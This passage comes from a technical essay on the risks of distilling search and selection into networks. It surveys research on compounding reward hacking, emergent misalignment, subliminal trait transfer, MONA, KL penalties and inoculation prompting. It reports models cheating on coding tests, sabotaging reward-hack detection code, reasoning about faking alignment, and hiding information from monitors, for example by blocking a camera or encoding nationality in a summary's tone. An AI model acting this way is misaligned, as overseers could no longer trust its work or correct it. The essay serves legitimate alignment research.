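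The calculation idealizes the selector by assuming that it ranks answers in the same strict order every time and puts the cheat above the honest programs. With a pass-or-fail test, the cheat would only tie with them. If 2% of the predictor's programs pass honestly, one in 20,000 passing programs would be a cheat, and further rounds wouldn't increase that share.

The formula also holds only if each round reproduces its target exactly, and finite training data can miss rare outputs. After the first round of selection, the cheat makes up 0.01% of the winners, so a training set of 1,000 winners has only about a 10% chance of containing it. If it is missing, the network isn't trained on the cheat directly, and learning to imitate the other winners may make the cheat even rarer. But networks can also generalize. If similar tricks work on many tasks, a few examples from some of those tasks may teach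 the network to cheat on the rest, and cheating could then spread faster than the formula predicts.

Compounding appears in real training, at least in the selector's scores. Sessa and colleagues trained networks to summarize articles by repeatedly distilling best-of-2 and best-of-4, updating the network that supplied the candidates every 1,000 steps. The selector's scores for these networks kept rising, while its scores for networks distilled only once, from best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, levelled off. Sessa and colleagues didn't measure how often any rare exploit appeared. Google later used a version of the repeated method, with two candidates at a time, to train its Gemma 1.1 open-weight models.

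### What chess networks learn from a search

The compounding formula describes a network's outputs, not how the network produces them. A network could reproduce a search's choices through a large collection of habits or by learning to do some searching itself. This difference affects whether distillation creates an inner optimizer.

The best evidence comes from chess, where researchers know what search looks like. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, combines a network with a tree search written in ordinary code. Training teaches the network to predict how often the search visited each possible move, so it learns to imitate the search's choices.

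Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied one of these networks with the external search switched off. It had been trained on records of searches guided by an earlier network. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version failed. Each puzzle has one winning line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply. The researchers then looked for signs that the network was working out the third move before choosing the first:

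- They replaced the network's internal state at one square with its state from a slightly altered position. Doing this in a middle layer, at the square where the third move would land, reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to take its probability from 50% to about 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, no other square had an effect nearly as large on average.
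- They found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero was enough to cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less. The network has about 1.5 million numbers of this kind.
- They trained a simple probe to read the third move's square from the network's internal state. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

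This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but only on unusually difficult positions and along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, which is closer to what people usually mean by search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested this on 609 puzzles with alternative solutions. When he disrupted the squares involved in one winning line, the network often switched to the other. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the signal for the seventh was weak. How the network looked ahead varied a great deal with the type of position.

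By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an inner optimizer also needs an explicit objective that guides its search. None of these experiments identified one in the network. The network can only choose chess moves, so it has no way to pursue anything else. Jenner and colleagues present their result as proof that networks can learn look-ahead without being specially designed for an experiment, and they note that chess may favour look-ahead more than most domains do.

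Distillation gives a network much of a search's strength, but not all of it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, a short program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate, without examining the positions that might follow.

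This system reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. Memorization can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The table compares the system with others in a tournament that used a separate rating scale.

| System | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |
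| Network trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, with the settings used for the training data) |

The AlphaZero and Leela figures without search are for the part of each network that proposes moves. Ruoss's network is rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, so it would be expected to score about 9% of the points in a match between them. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that greater scale alone may not close this gap. They did not examine the network's internals, so it is unclear whether it looks ahead as Leela's does.

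Distillation can also give a network habits that conflict with the search it learned from. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined what Leela's network would play if its computation stopped at each layer. The paper collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but the network finally played a different one. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet, safe move.

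The network still looked ahead in these cases. It represented the future moves of the winning line, and disrupting those representations affected its output. But its last layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal state to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela's search on the same positions and found that it would have chosen the correct move in 99.4% of them, so the training signal didn't favor caution there. The network had apparently learned that safe moves are usually good, which is true in most games, and it applied this habit where the search would have made an exception. They tested the cause in only one network and can't say exactly how it stores the preference. Still, a developer who distils a selector shouldn't assume that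 the network has learned the selector's criterion. As with the maze network that follows green arrows, a difference between what the network learned and the intended criterion may appear only outside the training examples.

### Traits that pass through the selector

A selector scores only some features of an output, but fine-tuning on accepted outputs makes all of their features more probable. Features that tend to accompany success therefore become more common, even if the selector doesn't score them.

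Suppose 10% of a network's answers include reasoning about how the tests might be fooled. These answers pass 6% of the time, and the others pass about 1.6% of the time, so about 2% pass overall. Among the answers that pass, about 30% contain this reasoning. If the network learns to reproduce those answers, it will reason about fooling tests about three times as often, even though the only selection criterion was passing the tests.

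A network can learn to cheat even if every answer it is trained on is honest. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used a prompt that encouraged a model to cheat on coding tests. They discarded every answer that cheated and trained the model on the honest ones, without the encouraging prompt. The trained model cheated more often than before. The researchers' explanation was that the honest answers still contained more reasoning about cheating than usual, and that the model learned this reasoning. A scaffold has the same basic setup if it uses a special prompt to get good candidates and then trains the network to produce the winners without that prompt.

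A trait can even pass through data with no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything other than plain numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The original named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy more than 60%. In another version, the numbers came from a model that earlier fine-tuning had made misaligned. Even after they removed numbers with sinister associations, the copy gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from ordinary models.

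The effect disappeared when the two models had different origins. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two networks start from the same weights, a small enough step of training one to imitate the other's outputs can't move it further from the other, whatever those outputs are about. These results suggest that the numbers carry traces of the particular weights that produced them, not a message that any reader could detect.

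This result has limited bearing on a network trained on its own unprompted samples, because the source then has no trait that the student lacks. It matters more when a developer first changes the source, for example by prompting it into a role or training it on something else. It also matters over repeated rounds, because an unwanted trait picked up in one round may persist through the next even if the selector removes every visible sign of it from the data.

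### When the network learns to cheat

If a frozen predictor writes a program that cheats, the result is one bad program. But when training rewards such a program, the network may learn something broader than that particular way of cheating.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in a prompt or by training it on made-up documents that described them. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in coding environments that came from Anthropic's real training process and were known to allow cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave badly in tests unrelated to coding rewards. For example, it cooperated with imaginary malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking,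 it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

The experiment was designed to make cheating likely by telling the model about exploits and choosing environments where they worked. It therefore shows what can happen after a network learns to cheat, but doesn't measure how often ordinary training leads to cheating. Several countermeasures reduced the wider misalignment.

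Fine-tuning can have similar effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, reports some misaligned behaviour in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on 6,000 invented coding answers that cheated by changing, skipping or hard-coding tests. The study also found that a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and became more deceptive about using tools as training went on, while a comparison model that didn't learn to cheat became less so. Training on selected outputs can therefore improve or harm a network's behaviour, depending partly on what the selector lets through.

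An earlier study by Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes gave malicious advice and claimed that humans should be enslaved, though nobody had trained it on such statements. One plausible explanation is that insecure code is more typical of a malicious author than of a careful one, so training on it makes the network more likely to write as a malicious author would on other subjects. This would fit a network that was first trained to predict text by many authors.

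*Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, tests whether models that learn to cheat in one way also cheat in others. The researchers built a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker and one secure checker, then fine-tuned open-weight models on some exploits and tested them on others. Qwen models got better at the new exploits only when explicitly asked to cheat, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models cheated more whether or not anyone asked. The training seems to have given the Qwen models a skill and the GPT-OSS models something closer to a tendency to cheat.

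Attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result have been less clear-cut. Outsiders don't have Anthropic's training environments or Claude's weights, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, built an open version at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four open-weight models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two GPT-OSS models, on competitive programming problems. The models consistently learned to cheat, but wider misalignment appeared less consistently. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports cheating without severe misalignment when reinforcement learning was the only training method.

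Together, these experiments make it fairly certain that a network can learn to cheat when training rewards cheating. Whether severe misalignment will follow is much less certain, and may depend on the model, what it had read about cheating, and whether it had learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor.

The derivation for accepted samples suggests that the risk also applies to training methods that developers don't call reinforcement learning. If a selector accepts a cheating program, fine-tuning on that program pushes the network in much the same direction as rewarding the program would. External selection with the same flawed selector would also release the program, but it wouldn't change how the network answers unrelated requests.

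### Comparing external and distilled selection directly

Researchers have compared the quality of outputs from external and distilled selection under the same selector. Sessa and colleagues measured the selector's scores and the distance from the original network, Swerdlow and colleagues measured success at robot tasks, and Ruoss and colleagues measured playing strength. None of them tested whether the distilled network had acquired new goals or habits that showed up in other settings.

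*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) makes the comparison most exactly. It defines a target distribution of answers meant to limit reward hacking and gives two ways to reach it. A scaffold can draw answers from a model already optimized for the flawed score and accept each with a calculated probability, without further training. Alternatively, the developer can add a bonus to the reward and fine-tune the base model. In test cases small enough to compute every probability, fine-tuning reached the target almost perfectly, even where a scaffold would have had to reject an impractical number of answers for each one it accepted.

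When external selection and training on selected outputs produce the same distribution of answers, no test on those prompts can tell them apart. Any difference in safety has to appear on other prompts, where the scaffold isn't selecting and only the weights matter. External selection doesn't change the weights, so on those prompts the network behaves as it did before. Testing a network before and after training, as in the studies of cheating, therefore already gives much of the comparison.

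Those studies mostly don't hold the amount of selection equal or start from a network trained only to predict. A fuller experiment would start with one pure predictor and one flawed selector. One system would run best-of-100 in a scaffold around the predictor, and the other would be a copy of the predictor with best-of-100 distilled into it. After checking that both systems cheated about equally often on the selector's own tasks, researchers would test the original network and the distilled copy without a selector, on requests such as questions about their aims or work on safety code. Repeating the distillation would show whether wider changes appear gradually or only once cheating becomes common.

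Iterated search could still cause a temporary version of the same problem. The high-scoring cheats in its prompts may lead the predictor to write as a dishonest author would on other matters. This effect should end when the scaffold clears the prompt.

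## Can a limited form of distillation keep part of the safety benefit?

A developer without enough compute to run best-of-100 for every answer can still train on selected outputs within limits. Several proposals restrict who does the selecting, how far ahead outcomes count toward the training signal, how much selection accumulates in the weights, or what the network learns from each chosen output.

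### Distilling a person with assistants

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed iterated distillation and amplification, which alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts, giving each part to a separate copy of the current network and combining the answers. In distillation, the developer trains the network to give the person's final answer directly. The next round uses copies of the improved network.

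Suppose the first network can do what a person does in an hour, and a person spends an hour directing ten copies of it. A second network that perfectly reproduced their combined work would do 11 hours of work in one pass. Repeating the process with each new network would bring the third to 111 hours and the fourth to 1,111. The gains multiply from round to round, as they do in repeated best-of-N.

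The proposal aims to keep the search readable as it runs, so that people can inspect every sub-question and partial answer. Training never depends on what happened after somebody used the final answer. The procedure resembles expert iteration, which took AlphaZero past human level, except that a person's judgement replaces the rules of the game. Unlike the rules of chess, which always identify the winner correctly, a person can accept a bad answer.

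Errors can also compound over rounds of distillation. Suppose a final answer needs ten partial answers to be right, and each is independently right 98% of the time. The final answer is then right about 82% of the time. If the next network is right 82% of the time on each of its ten parts, its final answer is right only about 13% of the time. The scheme therefore needs a person who catches most errors before distillation, and tasks that split into parts a person can check.

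The distilled network also gives its answer without the work that the slow version showed. A person can rerun the slow version to check a particular answer, but that doesn't show how the network reached it. Leela's networks came to prefer safe moves, a preference that the search they imitated did not have, and a network trained on a person's answers could differ from the person in a similar way.

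### Rewarding each step for what an overseer expects

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) applies human judgement to the steps of a long task. It is the method that Lindner described on AXRP, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested it at Google DeepMind. The reward for a step is

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much a step improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and training maximizes the sum for each step separately.

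In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage, and this score counted for a tenth as much as the score for the code. Suppose that thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, and that the code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is 0.09 + 0.6 for thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 for trivial ones, so training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing either kind of test is 0.09, so training favours neither.

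| Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code | Easy tests and poor code | Better code on separate, high-quality tests |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hiding the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decisions about as good as possible without the nationality |
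| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes | Pushing in one box |

To test whether the hidden information affected decisions in the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinarily trained agent's decisions became much less accurate, while the accuracy of MONA's barely changed. The training data created an unusually strong incentive to use nationality, because the correct decision always agreed with it and agreed with the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The researchers also once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that it favoured mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide the information.

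Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, an agent choosing a step gains nothing from controlling later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. An agent could also stumble on a longer cheat whose first step happens to look good.

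Another of their theorems shows how much depends on the overseer. If approval equals the true long-run value of each step under the original reward, MONA finds a policy that earns the highest possible total reward. When that reward has a flaw, the best policy may be the cheat. MONA's protection therefore comes from the overseer's failure to credit cheats that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

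1. The overseer judges whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer judges whether the step would help if the agent continued, without seeing what the agent does.
3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the resulting reward.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
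6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

The forecaster in the third method could be something like Scientist AI. But if the overseer asks how high the final score will be, even an honest forecaster might include the gain from a cheat without mentioning it. The overseer would need to ask about the intended result instead. The loan task showed the danger of using real outcomes. When a frozen copy of the model made the decision and the result served as approval, the agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries.

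MONA gives up strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Training with MONA would probably not have produced that move. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval is based on an expert's chances of success, MONA does at least as well as the expert, so the method can improve on pure imitation. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

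A small follow-up shows how hard it is to replace a perfect overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) started from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for the camera task. In that data, ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of attempts, while MONA never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures restate the original result, so they are not an independent replication. Heath then trained simple classifiers to recognize intended and cheating behaviour and used the difference between their estimates as the approval signal. The best run never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

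Heath's training run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat. The result is weak evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe, but it shows that an agent can avoid cheating by failing at everything. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar still presented MONA as a way to remove the incentive for cheats that an overseer can't detect, and reported no new experiments with it.

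### A budget for total selection

A developer could also limit how much selection is distilled into the weights. Each round of best-of-N makes any output at most N times as likely, so K rounds make it at most N^K times as likely. For example, two rounds of best-of-4 could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million cheat to at most 16 in a million.

Distilling a small amount of selection into a network can save much of the compute that full distillation would save. If a network reproduces best-of-16 exactly, a scaffold that draws six answers from it and keeps the best matches the quality of best-of-96 from the original predictor, with six draws per answer instead of 96. Only the best-of-16 selection is in the weights, and people can still read the rest of the selection in the scaffold.

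The limit follows from arithmetic, but it holds only when the network reproduces its training target. A network that generalizes from a few cheats could exceed the limit on prompts outside its training data. The developer therefore has to measure rare behaviour after each round as well as count the draws.

The budget also has to cover whole tasks, since the limit multiplies with each step. It has to cover the model's whole history too. If a company allows two rounds of best-of-4 in each of five model generations, the ten rounds together can make an output up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. The company would have to count from the original predictor, not from last year's model.

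### A penalty for moving away from the predictor

The more common restraint is a KL penalty, which reinforcement learning often subtracts from the reward to keep the model close to the original. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. If the selector overrates a cheat, the inflated reward therefore counts as false evidence for it, and a weaker penalty gives that evidence more weight.

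KL divergence is an average, so a limit on it is much looser than a limit on how much more likely each output can become. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats from the original model. A network trained to use up the same 1.8 nats could produce one particular one-in-a-million output about 17% of the time and behave normally otherwise, while best-of-16 would release it at most 16 times in a million.

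Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A developer usually wants the trained agent to stay close to the people the predictor learned from, but the penalty measures its distance from the predictor. Suppose those people would never press a certain button, but the predictor gives pressing it a probability of 0.1% because it has seen too little data to rule it out. An agent that matches the predictor, and so presses the button 0.1% of the time, has a KL divergence of zero from the predictor but an infinite divergence from the people.

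Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and favours simple ones. The argument has three steps:

1. Take any pattern that fits the training data. Add a rule that says "after event E, do whatever earns the most reward", where E is something that has never happened before.
2. The altered pattern fits the past data equally well, because E has not occurred. Its only disadvantage is the length of the added rule, so the predictor must give it some probability.
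3. An agent can wait for E and then follow the rule. The KL cost depends on the length of the rule and not on how long the agent follows it.

If the rule takes 30 bits to describe, the predictor assigns it roughly a billionth of its probability, and the agent can adopt it with certainty at a KL divergence of about 21 nats from the predictor. More human data alone doesn't close this gap, because there will still be simple events that have never happened. The divergence does increase as the simplest such events become more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it increases extremely slowly.

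Researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model that predicts text. One copy played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. It had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides were silent, the predictor assigned high probability to more silence, so most of the agent's KL divergence came at the start. When allowed 20 nats, the agent also changed the line spacing to fit in more empty replies. Cohen and colleagues point out that 10 nats corresponds to an event that occurs in about one in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student even that often.

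GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and preferred the untrained model's to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. The experiment shows that an agent can use a small budget to switch to simple, unhumanlike behaviour. The theorem also requires that the behaviour earning the most reward is usually simple, which the experiment doesn't show. The researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because the agent had not learned to earn much reward, so the penalty may sometimes hold training back more than the remaining runs suggest.

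These budgets are large by the standards of best-of-N. Best-of-60,000 would produce a divergence of 10 nats, and best-of-1.3-billion would produce 20. The theorem is less worrying for small selection budgets, since best-of-16 can make a one-in-a-billion pattern at most 16 times as likely. But a penalty that allows 0.1 nats per token would permit 25.6 nats over 256 tokens and 1,000 nats over a 10,000-token task. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence rather than the average per token.

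Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor instead. It keeps several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models assign an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and zero, the cautious predictor assigns it zero. The probabilities then sum to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a KL limit relative to this predictor is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people themselves. They had no practical way to build such a predictor. They also expect the restriction to limit performance, though not to cap it at human level.

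Farquhar and colleagues object, more practically, that the ordinary penalty is based on distance from the original model, which doesn't measure how dangerous a change is or how hard it is to supervise. A developer who can't detect a cheat also has no good way to tell how strong the penalty should be.

### Changing what the network learns from a cheat

Inoculation prompting changes the prompt that accompanies the selected outputs in training, but not the selector or the outputs themselves. If a selected program cheats, the developer adds an instruction to the prompt asking for code that only has to pass the given test. People leave the instruction out when they later use the network. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues hypothesize in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that this teaches the network to cheat only on request. A program that cheats because it was told to is little evidence about how the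 network should behave by default.

The inoculation experiments covered four settings where the fine-tuning data taught both a useful skill and a bad habit. In one, every program in the training data passed its visible test by returning a stored answer. Inoculation reduced cheating compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and with two of the four instructions tested, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before fine-tuning. Unrelated instructions did much worse, so the content of the instruction mattered.

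Small changes in wording also mattered. In a test of whether models agree with users who are wrong, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions that already brought out the bad behaviour before training tended to work best, so developers can screen candidates this way before training. This screening method failed for the untuned Qwen model, which did not follow the instructions at all.

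Recontextualization extends the idea to the network's own answers. The developer samples answers under one prompt and trains on them under another. For example, the scaffold could ask the network for a general solution, select a program, and then train the network on it as if the request had allowed cheating. Wichers and colleagues suggest doing this at every step of reinforcement learning. An earlier experiment changed the prompt in the opposite direction. It sampled honest answers under a prompt that encouraged cheating and trained on them without that prompt, and cheating increased. This is indirect evidence that the direction of the change matters, but it doesn't show that recontextualization works.

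The network still learns how to cheat. In the clearest example, *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated nearly 100% of the time when the prompt was present and almost never when it was absent. The safety benefit therefore depends on nobody writing anything that resembles the prompt.

Ordinary requests can easily resemble the inoculation prompt. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested models trained on insecure code with a prompt that called them malicious. The models behaved normally with an ordinary prompt, but "You are evil" brought back broad misalignment, and "You write secure code" did so to some degree. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with three training datasets. Harmless prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt triggered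 misalignment, even when they meant the opposite.

Training on the network's own outputs, as distillation usually does, reduced this problem but didn't remove it. The result matters in practice because, according to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production training. Their experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't measure how often the problem occurs in production.

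Researchers have also tried to change how a model regards cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training on about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, followed by reinforcement learning on coding problems that allow cheating. It concludes that the documents do not protect against wider misalignment. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) instead proposes adding the instruction to only some of the training data, and reports that this narrows the range of prompts that trigger the bad behaviour.

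### Labelling selected outputs by origin

A developer who includes selected outputs in the training data for a new predictor can label each one with its origin. For example, a label might record that a program was the best of 100 drafts on a certain test suite. The network then learns to predict selected programs when given that label and human programs when given a human source. This is the method from *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, with origin labels in place of quality grades.

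In the earlier example, selected AI programs made up a tenth of the data and raised an accurate predictor's use of the fastest method from 2% to 11.8%. With perfect labels, the predictor would use that method 2% of the time when asked for a human program and always when asked for a selected AI program. If a fifth of the AI programs lost their labels and were counted as human, the 2% would rise to about 4%, so even fairly good record-keeping would leave some contamination.

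Networks seem to learn this kind of distinction, though the boundary they learn can differ from the one in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained fish and a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, which has nothing to do with recipes.

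A similar test mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on standard questions but reached 22.3% on requests for answers formatted as Python strings. Training a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations didn't remove the effect either. A label might therefore keep unwanted behaviour out of most responses but leave it tied to other features the labelled data share. An auditor would have to test the network on requests that resemble the selected outputs, including ones without the label.

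Labels might also help a network generalize in a useful way. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adds descriptions of the evaluation to the training data. The goal is for a network trained under weak checks to behave well when told the checks are stronger. The paper's two experiments are small proofs of concept, and it would be risky to rely on a network's guess about what a stronger evaluator wants.

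Commercial use also limits the benefit of labelling. Customers want the selected programs, so a company would put the label in nearly every request, and the network would then behave like an ordinary distilled one. Labelling helps more when the developer also uses the network without the label for a different role, such as judging the risks of an action. Asking the network for more heavily selected work also means asking it to predict a more capable AI, which increases the danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

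### Retraining on records of deployment

Bengio and colleagues forbid rewarding a predictor for outcomes, but the next Scientist AI predictor may train on later observations as ordinary records. Each new predictor therefore learns from records of a world that the previous one influenced.

Repeated retraining can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast even when every forecast is scored only for accuracy. In Heitzig's startup example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both come true, and 0.8 is the tipping point between them. Suppose a simple forecaster begins at 0.7 and the developer retrains it each year on how similar startups did after the last forecast. Investors hold back, fewer than 70% of the startups succeed, and the next forecast is lower, so the forecasts fall towards 0.1 over time. If the first forecast had been 0.85, they would have climbed towards 0.9, so the starting forecast determines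 the outcome.

Scientist AI can avoid this drift if every record includes the forecast the scaffold released. The next predictor can then learn how success depends on the forecast, and the scaffold can use its published rule to choose among the consistent values. If the records contain only outcomes, the predictor has to infer the influence of earlier forecasts, which is much harder.

The records can also be incomplete in a way that depends on the outcome. If a procedure causes harm 10% of the time and people fail to record half of the harmful cases, the harm rate in the data will be about 5.3%. An ideal Bayesian predictor might work out that harmful cases are missing, but a real one could underestimate the risk, and its guardrail would then approve the procedure more often.

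The loop is more direct if the developer asks the new predictor what the old system would have released. Suppose the old scaffold picked the best of 100 draws and the dataset records each winning program as the system's output. An accurate predictor can then answer with a program of best-of-100 quality in a single draw. If the next scaffold picks the best of 100 such draws and its winners enter the next dataset, the selection compounds exactly as in repeated distillation. If the scaffold also selects by real results, such as donations from a fundraising letter, the chain amounts to slow outcome-based reinforcement learning, although every training run scores only predictions.

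The rule blocks the loop for questions about whether statements are true, but not for predictions of the system's own selected outputs. A developer could block it there too by excluding those outputs from the dataset, or by keeping them as labelled records and forbidding the scaffold to use predictions of them as candidate answers. Labelling alone would not be enough.

Retraining also affects the safety theorem. If each predictor starts from fresh random weights and has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of ten is dangerous is at most one in 100,000. Starting each new predictor from the previous one's weights would break this calculation, because the theorem assumes random initial weights when estimating how rare dangerous predictors are. The calculation also assumes that nobody has rigged the data, but a dangerous predictor could influence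 the records that train its successor. The argument for each generation therefore depends on the previous one having been safe.

The table compares the compromises. "Readable search" means people can still inspect how the system chose the answer it releases. "No long-horizon credit" means training doesn't reward an early step for later results.

| Compromise | Readable search | No long-horizon credit | Bounded selection | Capability kept |
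|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated distillation and amplification | During training only | Yes, if people judge the answers without seeing later results | No | Potentially high, for tasks that split into checkable parts |
| MONA | Only the overseer's judgements during training | Yes, unless approval depends on real outcomes | No | High with a good overseer, but not strategies the overseer can't foresee |
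| Small selection budget | Only for selection still done outside | Only if training scores steps separately | Yes, where the network reproduces its target | Moderate, and more with some outside selection |
| KL penalty | No | No | Only on average | High with a weak penalty |
| KL limit around a cautious predictor | No | No | Yes, relative to the trusted people | Above human level in theory, with pauses to ask for help |
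| Inoculation or recontextualization | No | No | No | Nearly all, in small tests |
| Labelling by origin | No, for labelled requests | Depends on how the developer selected the outputs | No | High when the request includes the label |
| Retraining on deployment records | Yes, if the system never imitates its own selected outputs | Yes, under the same condition | Yes, under the same condition | Gains from new evidence, but not from distillation |
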